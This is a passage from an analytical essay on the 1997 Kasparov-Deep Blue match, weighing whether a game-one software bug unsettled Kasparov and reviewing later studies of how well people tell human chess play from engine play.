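However, Hyatt knew the designer of the program he was defending, so he had his own reason to look for a sensible explanation. He credited Deep Blue with a very deep search on one move, but he did not think this gave Kasparov cause to panic, and he called that part of the story nonsense.

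Kasparov had also been puzzled by a Deep Blue move before. In the first game of the 1996 match, the machine let him take a pawn for no immediate return. According to TIME's *Did Deep Blue Beat Kasparov Because of a System Glitch?*, he later found that it had calculated far enough to see that it would win the material back. After that, he could naturally have guessed that another odd move came from deep calculation. But he recovered from the 1996 game and won that match, which is a reason to doubt that such a guess would have harmed him much.

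Someone in Kasparov's camp quite probably suggested that night that deep calculation explained the move. Kasparov himself has since said whether he came to believe it.

### Kasparov's denial

Campbell told Foo that nobody would ever know unless Kasparov spoke about it, and that she probably would not get to talk to him. She instead reached Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard, who had discussed the bug with him and had permission to pass on his answer. Kasparov called the idea "ridiculous" and said the move had no impact on him or his later play.

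Three years later, Kasparov addressed the matter in his memoir, *Deep Thinking*. In a review, *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Collins writes that Kasparov attacks Silver's version and also "takes a few swings at Silver's understanding of chess". Collins counts that version among the "myths" that had grown up around the match over 20 years. The memoir matters more than the message through Greengard because in it Kasparov answers in his own words.

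Kasparov's denial is not conclusive. Silver's story makes him look gullible, which gives him a reason to reject it, and people are often wrong about what influenced them. But the story also gives him an excuse, since he could blame the defeat on a software error instead of his own play or the machine's strength. Hyatt complained that he had never seen so much excuse-making for a loss, and noted that most of it did not come from Kasparov.

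Kasparov's statements from May 1997 are better evidence, because the bug was not yet public and he had no story about it to confirm or deny. Fine reports that at the press conference after game six, Kasparov called game two "the crucial game" and said that he had "never recovered from it". Hyatt and another member of the forum, who both followed the affair closely, could not remember Kasparov ever mentioning a move from game one as a problem.

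Hyatt also pointed to Kasparov's mood, writing that he was "all grin" after game one and that the grin was gone after game two. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Kasparov's helpers are said to have studied the rook move later that night, after he had left the auditorium. His cheerfulness there cannot show what he thought the next morning.

### What he expected in game two

Greengard's description of game two suggests that Kasparov had not concluded overnight that Deep Blue could look 20 moves ahead, because that belief should have changed how he played the next day. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov used to set lures that computers always fell for, and that he set another one in this game. Kasparov assumed that "being a computer, it's probably going to play this, this and this".

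Offering pawns as bait only works against a machine that cannot foresee the consequences of taking them. The grandmasters watching predicted a line in which Black's counterplay starts on the sixth ply. A program might search that far and still misjudge the resulting position. But a player who thought the machine could follow every line for 40 plies would expect it to calculate where the counterplay led, and would be unlikely to offer the pawns.

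By 2014 Greengard had worked for Kasparov for 14 years, so he joined him about three years after the match and presumably learned about the lure from Kasparov. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich mention no trap. They call the closed opening part of Kasparov's "anticomputer strategy," but he could have chosen it whether he thought Deep Blue was an ordinary program or feared its calculation. Ordinary programs played closed positions badly, and such positions also left less to calculate.

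A milder version of Silver's claim avoids this difficulty. Perhaps the rook move left only a doubt, which Kasparov set aside until 37.Be4 seemed to confirm it. The forum member who could not recall any such interview allowed that game one might have "sown some of the seeds", and Silver, in the passage about 20 moves, places the belief during game two. But in this version, Kasparov's opinion of the machine changes when it plays 37.Be4, and that move had nothing to do with the bug. The rook move could have added to his alarm, but it is hard to say how much, since the bishop move alarmed many people who had not thought about the rook move.

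### Why he resigned

Greengard agrees with Campbell that Kasparov resigned partly because he trusted the machine. He told Foo that a player in a bad position against a human thinks "maybe he made a mistake in his calculations" and tries his luck, but "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt". Greengard and Campbell differ only on where that trust came from. Greengard thinks Deep Blue played so strongly earlier in the same game that Kasparov no longer knew what he was facing.

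Observers had reached a similar view long before anyone could connect it with a bug. A chess column in The Spectator (1997), published six days after the match, argued that Kasparov had "defeated himself" by letting the machine's calculating ability awe him, and gave his resignation in game two as its example.

Kasparov could have felt that awe without the rook move, 44...Rd1. By 1997, every strong player knew that computers rarely missed short tactics, so he could easily have assumed that Deep Blue would not allow a series of checks.

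If game one had ended with 44...Rf5, Kasparov would still have faced 37.Be4 the next day, in a poor position and with the same general respect for computers as calculators. It seems more likely than not that he would have resigned anyway. The bug caused the resignation only if these pressures were not quite enough by themselves and the memory of one odd move from the day before made the difference. That could have happened, but Kasparov says it did not, and no witness has described it.

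### The rest of the match

The last step of Silver's explanation starts from the fact that game two hurt Kasparov badly, which Kasparov himself confirmed. Jonathan Schaeffer, who watched the match, wrote at the end of May on a University of Alberta page (1997) that learning he had resigned a drawn game appeared to shake Kasparov's confidence for the rest of the match. Kasparov was reacting to his own oversight, which would have hurt him regardless of what caused it.

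But games three to five, all draws, do not look like the landslide that Foo described. By Schaeffer's account, Kasparov had a strategic advantage in each and missed a win in at least one. *Man vs Machine* adds that in game four he ran short of time and may have missed a win because of the inferior moves he then played in a hurry. The loss in game two supposedly convinced him that Deep Blue had none of a computer's weaknesses, but he was still trying to exploit them two days later, when he opened game three with 1.d3, a pawn move that masters rarely choose, to take Deep Blue out of its opening library.

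The Independent's columnist thought game five did more than any other to break Kasparov's spirit. Deep Blue let Kasparov win a kingside pawn and push his own pawn there towards promotion, and used the time to bring its rook, knight and king close to his king. When they agreed to a draw after 49...Kb4, Kasparov's pawn was one step from becoming a queen. He would then have had a queen, a rook and a knight against a rook, a knight and three pawns, but Deep Blue would still have drawn by perpetual check with its rook, the kind of draw Kasparov had missed in game two.

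That draw came one day before game six, while the rook move came eight days before it. Kasparov was also under other strains, unrelated to how deeply Deep Blue calculated. Friedel had described him as "very tense" before the match and called the possibility of losing terrifying. Afterwards, Kasparov complained that he had expected the spirit of the Philadelphia match and had realised too late that IBM only wanted to beat him.

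Hyatt thought it "a stretch" that a strange move in the first game, Deep Blue's 44...Rd1, could make someone transpose moves in the sixth. He considered Kasparov's 7...h6 in that game an ordinary slip. If he was right, exhaustion or low spirits could have contributed, but both had more recent causes than 44...Rd1.

If Kasparov instead played 7...h6 deliberately, as he later said, the move counts against Silver's explanation. In that case he expected the computer to refuse a sacrifice whose gain it could not calculate. White's attack was so strong that a machine looking 20 moves ahead might well have calculated the gain. So on May 11 he staked the match on Deep Blue having the usual limits of a chess program, and he would have lost game six, at least, by underrating it.

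### How the press merged two moves

Some press reports made Silver's explanation look better supported than it was by linking Kasparov's known reactions to the wrong move. Ubergizmo (2012) discussed the right move but dropped Campbell's "may have", stating as fact that the rook move "deeply concerned Kasparov" and that he concluded Deep Blue was playing at a higher level than him. It also called the move one of the most important in the two matches, although it only shortened a lost game.

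Finley's article in Wired had left open which game the faulty move came from. In 2015, TIME, citing Wired, wrongly linked the move to game two. Its article says that Deep Blue dominated that game, that Kasparov walked away from the board, and that a surprising, "un-machine-like" move had convinced him that IBM was cheating. It then suggests that this move was the glitch, a random choice by a computer with too many options.

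Kasparov became suspicious because of 37.Be4, but Deep Blue's log shows that the move came from an ordinary search, run after Hoane had fixed the bug. A random choice among White's 37 legal moves would also have been unlikely to produce it, with a chance of less than 3 percent.

The merged version is persuasive because it appears to supply the evidence that Silver's explanation lacks. Plenty of evidence shows that 37.Be4 disturbed Kasparov, including his own remarks to the audience two days later, but almost none shows that 44...Rd1 did. Once a writer treats them as one move, everything Kasparov said about game two seems to be about the bug, and his denial that the bug affected him seems to contradict his own words. He has been fairly consistent, blaming game two from the day the match ended and saying, when asked, that the move in game one had not mattered.

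### How much of the result the bug could explain

The bug could have cost Kasparov the match without causing a collapse in game six. He lost by one point, so a draw in either game two or game six would have tied the match, and draws in both would have won it for him 3½–2½. Silver's claim therefore depends mostly on the resignation in game two, and the later steps matter only to whether the bug also cost Kasparov a win.

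Of the five steps, only the bug is well established. The misreading by Kasparov's camp is plausible but rests on hearsay. It is also plausible that he overrated Deep Blue when he resigned, as his own aide says, but the best evidence is that the machine's play in game two caused this. He did lose confidence afterwards, though games three to five and his explanation of 7...h6 are hard to reconcile with the idea that he thought the machine could see everything.

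The person who argued longest with Hyatt defended the story but reached a similar judgment. He thought it "silly to blame this bug for Kasparov's loss" and called the bug one factor that may have worked against Kasparov. Even this modest claim holds only if Kasparov believed his helpers' explanation on the night of May 3. A note from that night, or a statement from Friedel or Dokhoian about what Kasparov concluded, would be better evidence than more retellings of Silver's chapter.

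## Why strong players saw a mind behind the moves

Many strong players besides Kasparov thought Deep Blue had played game two like a person. The columnist in The Independent called its quiet 36th and 37th moves "a very human sort of decision for a machine to make". Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich found it eerie to watch a machine form a plan and carry it out patiently. At the press conference, a visibly pleased Joel Benjamin said everyone had seen a beautiful game of "chess", not "computer chess".

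Schaeffer and Plaat, who report Benjamin's remark, knew far more about chess programs than most of the audience, and they agreed with him. They imagined using the game for a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by its behaviour alone, and thought few judges would pick White as the computer. Chabris expected masters who had never seen games two and six to guess that a grandmaster played White and a computer played Black in both. For game six they would have been partly right, because grandmasters had chosen the winning sacrifice.

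None of these writers showed the game to players who did not know a computer was playing. Neither did the grandmasters mentioned in the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997). They said they would have thought Kasparov was facing one of the great human players if they had not been told otherwise, but that is easy to say in hindsight.

A chess columnist in The Independent dissented. He thought the game proved only that a human can play like a machine when something unexpected happens, and that Kasparov had misunderstood closed positions. Computers were weak in them only when nothing was going on, he argued, and here the locked centre helped Deep Blue concentrate on the side of the board that mattered.

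Chess players readily supply reasons for a move, as they did for Deep Blue's 23rd, which shifted a rook from e1 to c1 for no apparent purpose. The first columnist explained that the rook discouraged a pawn capture that would have exposed Black's queen, and prepared a pawn advance to c4. Kasparov stopped the advance by putting his own pawn on c4, which gave up his chances on that side of the board and allowed 26.f4. The columnist concluded that Deep Blue must have worked all this out before moving the rook.

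The machine's builders could not have confirmed that. Campbell said of one of its moves that "you can never know for sure exactly why it did what it did", and the Washington Examiner's columnist applied the remark to the rook move. At move 23, Deep Blue's search could have reached 26.f4, only six plies later. But according to the log, at move 26 the search switched between f4 and a bishop retreat until time ran out, and a grandmaster who had spent three moves preparing the pawn advance would hardly have been so undecided.

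### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), published 26 years before the match, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies, which he called stances, that an opponent might use to predict a chess computer's moves.

An opponent who takes the physical stance predicts the machine's moves from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but nobody could trace every current through a computer to guess its next move. People therefore save the physical stance for obvious breakdowns, such as a computer that isn't plugged in.

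The design stance means predicting what a thing will do from how its makers designed it to work. Someone who knew exactly how a chess program was designed could follow its instructions and arrive at its move. The prediction holds only while every part works as designed.

A player who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as if it had beliefs and goals. He asks what it is trying to achieve and what information it has, works out the most rational move, and expects the computer to play it. This works only if the machine functions as designed and the design is good. Dennett recommended the stance to anyone who could not predict the machine another way, without claiming that a computer really has beliefs. He thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict.

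Kasparov prepared for Deep Blue from a rough version of the design stance. He did not know its program, so he planned around a simplified description of how chess programs work. The grandmasters who predicted 36.Qb6 reasoned in the same way. At move 37 the intentional stance would have served them better. A player who forgot that White was a computer and looked for White's best move could have found 37.Be4, which later engines rate well above the alternatives. At move 45 Kasparov did expect Deep Blue to choose rationally, and he missed the draw. He might have looked for it if he had remembered that chess programs have a search horizon.

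Neither Dennett's intentional stance nor his design stance can predict the effects of a software bug. Deep Blue played 44...Rd1 in game one, but a player looking for Black's most rational move would have expected 44...Rf5. So would someone who knew how the program was supposed to work, because the time control was meant to end the search and let the program play the move it had found. Dennett wrote that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction, but his examples are a missing plug and flood water, and nothing in Deep Blue's circuits had broken.

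Dennett also counts the program as part of a computer's design. This complicates the matter because someone with the faulty code could in principle have predicted the switch to 44...Rd1 by following the instructions as written rather than as intended. Programmers look for bugs in roughly this way, but Kasparov's helpers did not have the code.

Dennett's account also fits what Kasparov's camp reportedly concluded that night. He wrote that when people wrongly predict someone's behaviour, they first suppose that the person lacked some information or had other goals, and they question the person's rationality last. In the story about 44...Rd1, the helpers still assumed that the machine played rationally, but they changed their estimate of its information and decided that it must have calculated further than they could.

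### The chance of a human helper

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives a rough idea of how suspicious Kasparov should have been when Deep Blue declined the pawns. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose Kasparov put the chance of a human helper at 2 percent before game two. Suppose he also thought that White would decline the pawns 80 percent of the time with a helper, but only 2 percent of the time if the machine played alone. In 10,000 such games, 200 would have a helper, and White would decline the pawns in 160 of them. White would also decline the pawns in 196 of the 9,800 games without a helper. A human would therefore have helped in 160 of the 356 games in which White declined the pawns, or about 45 percent.

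Now suppose the machine's search finds that the pawn-winning line fails, and the machine declines it 90 percent of the time. Without a helper, it leaves the pawns alone in 8,820 games. Of the 8,980 games with this move, a human chose it in only 160, or less than 2 percent. The move is very slight evidence against a helper, since the machine is a little more likely than a person to play it.

The arithmetic and the starting suspicion are the same in both cases, and only the description of the machine differs. The table lists some other starting points.

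| Chance of a helper before the move | Chance that the machine declines the pawns | Chance of a helper after the move |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 45% |
| 2% | 50% | 3% |
| 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 2% | 82% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |

The table includes a 50 percent row because 90 percent may be too high. At move 36 the choice was so close that two versions of Hyatt's program picked different moves after a day's search. Even at 50 percent, the chance that a human helped hardly rises.

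People could reasonably disagree about the starting probability that a human was helping Deep Blue. *IBM's Chess Players* (Bloomfield and Vurdubakis, 2008) retells a famous precedent for a hidden player. Wolfgang von Kempelen's Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, toured Europe in the 1780s and beat most of its opponents. The mathematician Robert Willis later showed that the cabinet had room for an adult of normal size, and the noise of the machinery covered any sounds the player made. By contrast, William Neveitt, a graduate student in artificial intelligence, told MIT News (1997) that rigging Deep Blue "isn't like crawling in with a screwdriver". But someone who started at 10 percent and understood the machine correctly would still end at 9 percent.

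Kasparov could have reasoned well just by allowing that his picture of the machine might be out of date. Suppose he had given a 10 percent chance that IBM had built a machine able to see the line fail, and kept his other figures. After Deep Blue declined the pawns, an improved machine would have become the most likely explanation, at about 72 percent. The probability of a human helper would have been about 13 percent, and the old machine making a rare choice would have accounted for the rest.

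Deep Blue had surprised Kasparov in this way once before, when it offered a pawn in the first game of the 1996 match. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he called the offer "a wonderful and extremely human move" and wrote that he had thought no computer would make it. He was reassured to learn that the machine had calculated as far as winning the pawn back six moves later, and he spent the rest of that match giving it nothing concrete to calculate towards. He now expected it to search more deeply but still thought it played for material, so a quiet bishop move that won nothing did not fit his understanding of the machine.

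Deep Blue's depth had not changed much since then. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), written with Seirawan, the computer scientists Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata estimated that each extra ply multiplied the machine's work by four or five, so doubling its speed added at most half a ply. Yet they wrote that every grandmaster who watched remarked on a change in the quality of its play. Simon and Munakata credited added chess knowledge, above all the program's use of different weights in different kinds of position, so that a bishop might be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than with another. They had not worked on Deep Blue, but Hsu and Campbell, who had, later described the improvements in much the same way.

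### Whether projection explains the mistakes

The usual explanation for the reaction to Deep Blue is that people projected a mind onto a machine. Prospect's *The next move* goes too far in calling the whole reaction "superstition" on the grounds that Deep Blue deserved words like "brilliance" no more than a storm cloud or a chainsaw does. Asking what a chainsaw wants doesn't help anyone predict what it will do, but Dennett thought it useful to treat a machine as rational if it found good moves rather reliably, and *The next move* concedes that Deep Blue did.

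Dennett also doubted that Kasparov and Deep Blue chose their moves in such different ways. In *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007), he argued that Kasparov's brain must also search through possibilities and discard most of them, and that "intuition" only means Kasparov doesn't know how he gets his results. Dennett admitted that nobody knows how Kasparov's brain does this, so his argument challenges confident claims that the two differ in kind but doesn't prove them wrong.

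Projection explains some of the mistakes made during the match much better than others.

Kasparov suspected a human helper behind 37.Be4 because he was sure that Deep Blue had no judgment of its own. That was close to the opposite of projecting a human mind onto the machine. He did project one when he wrote in Time that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger", an explanation of the move incompatible with his first. The log contains nothing corresponding to a sense of danger, only a falling score for the queen move.

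Kasparov was also partly right that the play had something human in it. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (van Gelder, 1997) argues that computers had begun to play in a more human style because their programmers had given them so much human chess knowledge. It adds that Kasparov could no longer reliably tell a machine from a person by the moves alone, but cites no test of this. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis treat human contributions as an essential part of any performance by an intelligent machine. In game two, those contributions included Benjamin's advice about rooks and a year's work on the weights. Kasparov suspected that people had intervened during the game, but they had done their work beforehand.

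Reading depth into 44...Rd1 fits the idea of projection best, because the move came from a bug and Kasparov's camp reportedly found a purpose in it. Others may have done the same. *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (Nautilus, 2014), citing Hsu's memoir, reports that outside analysts disagreed over whether a mysterious move, later traced to a bug, was weak or obliquely strategic. But the article is unreliable on this episode. It suggests that Kasparov mistook something like random play for a human intuition of danger, which conflates the bug with his remark about game two. It also dates the bug's repair to after game four, not to the night after game one. Even if the later date were right, the bug would not explain 37.Be4, which the log shows came from the search.

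Even for 44...Rd1, "projecting intent" is a little loose. Kasparov's camp is supposed to have credited the machine with a very long calculation, which overestimated an ability everyone knew it had. If Kasparov accepted their explanation, which he has never confirmed, he did not need to imagine anything like a human mind.

Kasparov's resignation in game two involved still less projection. He explained it in Time two weeks after the match: "I trusted the machine's calculations, thinking it would not miss such a continuation". This is more direct evidence than his remark in the auditorium about the "easy" draw, although he wrote it after others had shown him the line and may have remembered his reasoning as clearer than it was. A person can trust a pocket calculator this way without supposing that it thinks. Kasparov trusted the machine's calculations too far, since the draw lay beyond its search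 horizon.

Kasparov therefore underestimated Deep Blue's judgment at move 37 and overestimated its calculation at move 45. A better idea of what the program could evaluate and how far ahead it could look would have helped him. Being told not to see a mind in the machine would have corrected neither error, and at move 37 it would have strengthened the suspicion that a grandmaster was secretly helping.

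### What Kasparov could reasonably suspect

There is a good case that Kasparov's suspicion was reasonable given what he could know at the time. He misjudged the machine, but specialists had misjudged it too. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that after the 1996 match he had told his artificial intelligence students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. Seirawan expected Kasparov to win quite easily and was stunned when he didn't.

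IBM's publicity reinforced the old view of chess computers as fast calculators. According to Seirawan and colleagues, the company avoided talking about artificial intelligence and put almost all its emphasis on the parallel computer and the number of positions it examined. The Washington Examiner quotes Hoane as saying "we play chess through sheer speed of calculation". IBM gave the least publicity to the machine's chess knowledge, which was the important change in 1997. An outsider who believed the publicity would have expected the 1997 machine to be a faster version of the 1996 one, with the same weaknesses.

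The change between the first two games also puzzled Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich, who describe a machine that was materialistic in game one and a day later treated material as unimportant. The 15-minute pause at move 35 puzzled them too, because they took it as obvious that IBM had programmed the computer to move every three or four minutes. That assumption was wrong, as was the belief about pawns, but they had no way to look this up, and a sudden change in both style and tempo does look like human intervention.

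Kasparov's side also had better explanations that evening for the change in Deep Blue's play, ones that didn't require a human helper. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich thought that IBM's team had apparently changed the scoring between games, and that this would account for the way Deep Blue smothered Black's play. They even considered that IBM might have set a trap by letting Deep Blue play in its old style in game one.

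It was therefore reasonable for Kasparov to wonder whether a person had helped the machine and to ask for the logs, which could show whether the search had produced the move. It was harder to justify hinting at a foul before an audience on May 6, when he mentioned Maradona. His team knew on the night of game two that they had "nothing solid to go on", and neither he nor they have ever described any evidence that emerged between that night and his remark.

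## How well people tell human from machine play

Kasparov was one player judging one machine under the strain of a public match, so his mistakes do not show how well chess players in general can tell whether a human or a machine chose a move. Researchers have since tested other players on this under controlled conditions.

The idea of testing this is about as old as computer chess. In 1948 Alan Turing described a game in which a judge exchanges written chess moves with an unseen opponent and must decide whether that opponent is a person or a machine. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) notes that Turing wanted the human contestant to be "a rather poor" player, and that he reported the judge could not tell the two apart. The paper also cites studies in which weaker players relied more on search and stronger players more on recognising familiar positions. A weak player therefore chooses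 moves somewhat like a program does, so Turing's version may have been easy for the machine to pass.

At a chess festival in Hamburg in 1980, the German grandmaster Helmut Pfleger played a computer without knowing it. Founding members of ChessBase, the company that makes Fritz, arranged the game, according to Gizmodo's *The “chess Turing test”*. Whatever Pfleger made of his opponent, one game against one grandmaster could show little about how well people tell human from machine play.

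### Twenty-four players and four opponents

Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, had 24 people play eight games each and say after every game whether the opponent was a human or an engine. Each player faced four opponents twice. One was an amateur rated 1136, the same man every time. Another was Maia, a neural network trained on human games to predict the moves of a player rated about 1100. The other two were Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program of the time, set to level 4 of 20 and to full strength.

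The players were amateurs with an average rating of 1564 on the scale used by Lichess, a free chess website. Kasparov's 2820 is on a different scale. The amateurs always had White, started from a quiet and roughly level position at move 10, and had five minutes for the whole game. The experimenter entered every reply after about ten seconds, because a strong engine sometimes finds the best move in under a second and its speed might have revealed it. Kasparov's helpers had also used timing as a cue when a 15-minute pause made them suspicious.

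| Opponent | Called human | Called engine | Correct | Correlation between a player's rating and answering "human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human amateur | 34 | 14 | 71% | −0.12 |
| Maia | 33 | 15 | 31% | 0.38 |
| Stockfish, level 4 | 18 | 30 | 63% | 0.09 |
| Stockfish, full strength | 12 | 36 | 75% | −0.37 |

The players were right in 115 of the 192 games, or 60 percent. Answering "engine" every time would have scored 75 percent, but the players knew only that the proportions might vary, and they split their answers almost evenly. They mistook a program for a person in 44 percent of the games against programs, more often than they mistook the amateur for a program (29 percent of the games against him or her).

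Maia accounts for much of this. The players called it human 33 times out of 48 and called the actual human player human 34 times, so in practice they could not tell the two apart. Most of their verdicts on Maia were wrong, but they were about as confident in them as in their verdicts on the others.

Stronger players recognised full-strength Stockfish more often, but they were also more likely to take Maia for a person. With only 24 players, both correlations could be due to chance, although Eisma and colleagues treat the first as established in their conclusion. They explain the second by saying that strong players are better at recognising human moves and had not realised that an engine could play them. Rating made almost no difference to how well players identified the amateur or the weakened Stockfish.

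### The cues they used

Eisma and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to summarise the reasons players gave. Players who thought they faced a person mostly pointed to blunders and missed chances. Those who suspected an engine cited great precision and moves without an obvious purpose. Players used words such as "weird" and "odd" most often about games against the weakened Stockfish, which plays strongly but occasionally picks a lower-ranked move.

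Players often drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Some decided that the weakened Stockfish was an engine because it missed obvious checkmates, while others decided it was a person for the same reason. Several who took the amateur for a program cited his simple mistakes, which they attributed to a low-level engine.

Players also took declined captures as evidence of both human and machine play. Players who identified full-strength Stockfish mentioned that it avoided obvious captures, and players who took the weakened version for a person mentioned that it did not capture pieces when it could. In 1997 Kasparov had treated Deep Blue's refusal of pawns as a sign of human help, but some of the 2024 players took similar restraint as a sign of a machine, presumably because the engines they knew no longer grabbed pawns as programs had in the 1990s.

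The experiment has a flaw that its authors acknowledge. The players could have guessed their opponent fairly well just from whether they were winning, because they were stronger than the amateur and Maia and mostly beat them, but nearly always lost to full-strength Stockfish. The results therefore don't show how much the players learned from the style of the moves.

### Programs that imitate people

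The usual way to weaken a chess engine is to limit how many plies it searches. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the paper that introduced Maia, an engine designed to play like a human, tested 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited to a different depth, on how well they predicted the moves of players with various ratings. Limiting the depth did not produce a good model of human play, evidently because a shallow search makes different mistakes from a weak player. Leela, which is built on the same principles as DeepMind's AlphaZero, also predicted human moves poorly.

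Programs trained on human games predict human moves better, but they still miss more than four in ten. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a program called Allie on 91 million fast games from Lichess. Its first choice matched the human's move in 55.7 percent of test positions, compared with 51.6 percent for Maia. *Amadeus* (2026), a paper about modelling individual players, reports 57.1 percent for a later generation of Maia, though perhaps not on the same positions.

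People differ so much in what they play that a single move is rarely enough to show that a human played it. However, *Amadeus* cites work showing that a program can identify a player from a long record of their decisions alone. Kasparov compared only two moves, 37.Be4 and 45.Ra6, from a 45-move game.

Allie also imitates how people use their time. It predicts how long a human would think about a position and searches more where people would think longer. Its predicted times correlated with real ones at 0.70. It also learned to resign, and did so in 86 percent of the positions where the human had resigned and in 0.1 percent of those where the human had played on.

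Zhang and colleagues then put four versions of Allie and one of Maia on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 games against them. In a survey afterward, 28.9 percent strongly agreed that Allie was humanlike, compared with 24.8 percent for Maia. The best version of Allie adjusted its strength to opponents rated from 1000 to 2600 and was off by only 49 points on average, so players could not easily use the result of a game as a clue, as they could in the experiment by Eisma and colleagues. But the Lichess players knew they were facing a bot, so the survey measured how well a known program imitated a person rather than whether players could detect one.

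Players across the range of ratings named different giveaways:

- A player rated 912 thought a human would have gone straight for checkmate when Allie stopped to collect pawns and make a second queen.
- A player rated 1998 noticed that Allie took a few seconds to capture a rook at the end of a combination, when a person who had planned it would have captured at once.
- A player rated 2038 complained of a sacrifice that led nowhere and "seemed to come out of nowhere".
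- A player rated 2004 found it least human that Allie was willing to exchange pieces when it was already a piece behind. Strong players usually avoid this, because fewer pieces leave fewer chances for the opponent to go wrong.

The last two comments draw on more chess knowledge than the first, and perhaps stronger players notice subtler things. But the authors selected these examples, which do not show whether noticing more makes a player's verdict more accurate. The player rated 2004 admitted that knowing he was playing a bot had influenced his opinion, and said he would probably have suspected nothing in a normal game.

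One result suggests that he was right to doubt it. Many players criticized Allie's late blunders, yet its predictions of human moves became more accurate as games went on and were best in the last few turns. The players may have been criticizing the part of the game where Allie played most like a person. Zhang and colleagues blame the players' knowledge that their opponent was a bot, and they call for a proper Turing test in which nobody knows whether the opponent is a program or a human of similar strength.

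In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to the internal workings of a strong chess engine so that it could imitate players of different levels. They report that it blundered under time pressure in the same ways people do, and that its play passed as human in most trials. That pass rate needs comparing with how often judges accept real people as human, which was only 71 percent of the time in the 2024 experiment. Maia already came close to that, at 69 percent.

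### Move 37 in Go

The best-known surprising move by a computer comes from Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind, played the Korean champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, call it an exceptionally strong, novel idea and their prime example of something a machine knew and people did not. Most of the authors worked at DeepMind, but the opinion is widely shared. (That 37.Be4 was also a 37th move in a second game is a coincidence, and Go players count each side's moves separately.)

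AlphaGo's move in 2016 and Deep Blue's 44...Rd1 in game one in 1997 both looked strange, and spectators could not tell from the move alone whether the machine had seen further than they had. Assuming that it had was correct for AlphaGo, but if Kasparov's camp assumed the same of Deep Blue, it was wrong, because a bug produced the move.

Assuming there is a good reason for a strong program's move is still a sensible general policy, as Deep Blue's own team found, but it doesn't help an observer decide whether a particular move is an exception. To decide that, the observer needs some analysis of what follows the move, or the program's own output.

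The move 37.Be4 differs from both. Other strong players could explain why it was good using existing ideas about chess. It surprised Kasparov because he did not expect a computer to play it, whereas AlphaGo's move went against what professionals believed about Go.

### Teaching grandmasters a machine's ideas

Schut and colleagues also tested whether experts can learn to understand such moves. They used AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself. To choose a move, AlphaZero examines possible continuations and rates some above others. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal activity that were consistently stronger along the higher-rated continuations, and treated each pattern as a candidate "concept".

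The researchers kept only concepts that were both teachable and new. A concept was teachable if another program improved at a task after seeing positions that illustrated it, and new if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people. For each remaining concept, they found chess positions that called for it and turned these into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

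In one puzzle, most players would use a rook to keep attacking Black's exposed king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row and regroups on the other side of the board, which gives Black time to recover. According to the researchers, this is the only plan that keeps an advantage. In another puzzle, a grandmaster immediately made a natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, to draw a Black pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn on h6 weakened Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen some moves later. The sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

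Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each tried a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and predicted continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
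| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, though one barely improved. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts they studied, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, a measure of how far chance might have moved the average, but that looks too small. With 8 gains, 3 ties and 2 losses making a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that, so it is probably real, but less certain than they reported.

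It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The researchers assigned puzzles randomly to the first and last rounds, but some puzzles may have been harder than others, and no control group solved them without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The researchers concede that the training may only have prompted the grandmasters to look for unnatural moves in general, though they think this is less likely with players who search for hidden ideas every day. A solution counted as correct when it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the study measured how well the grandmasters predicted the machine's moves.

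Before the training, some of the best players in the world had chosen AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the puzzles. The researchers had picked positions that people tend to play differently from AlphaZero, so the result doesn't estimate how often grandmasters disagree with engines in ordinary games. It does show that a champion can fail to foresee a machine's move, and find it "not natural", even when the machine is working properly. After seeing how play continued, the grandmasters still described the ideas as "clever" and "very nice".

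### What carries over to 1997

The experiments suggest caution about anyone's impression that a move or a game was human. In the test by Eisma and colleagues, players called the real human a human 71 percent of the time and the two versions of Stockfish 31 percent of the time. Such a verdict therefore slightly more than doubles the odds that the opponent was a human rather than an engine. If Kasparov's impression of game two had been equally reliable, it would have raised an initial 2 percent suspicion of human play to about 4 percent, and a 10 percent suspicion to about 20 percent. This estimate excludes Maia because, unlike Deep Blue, it was trained to imitate people's mistakes.

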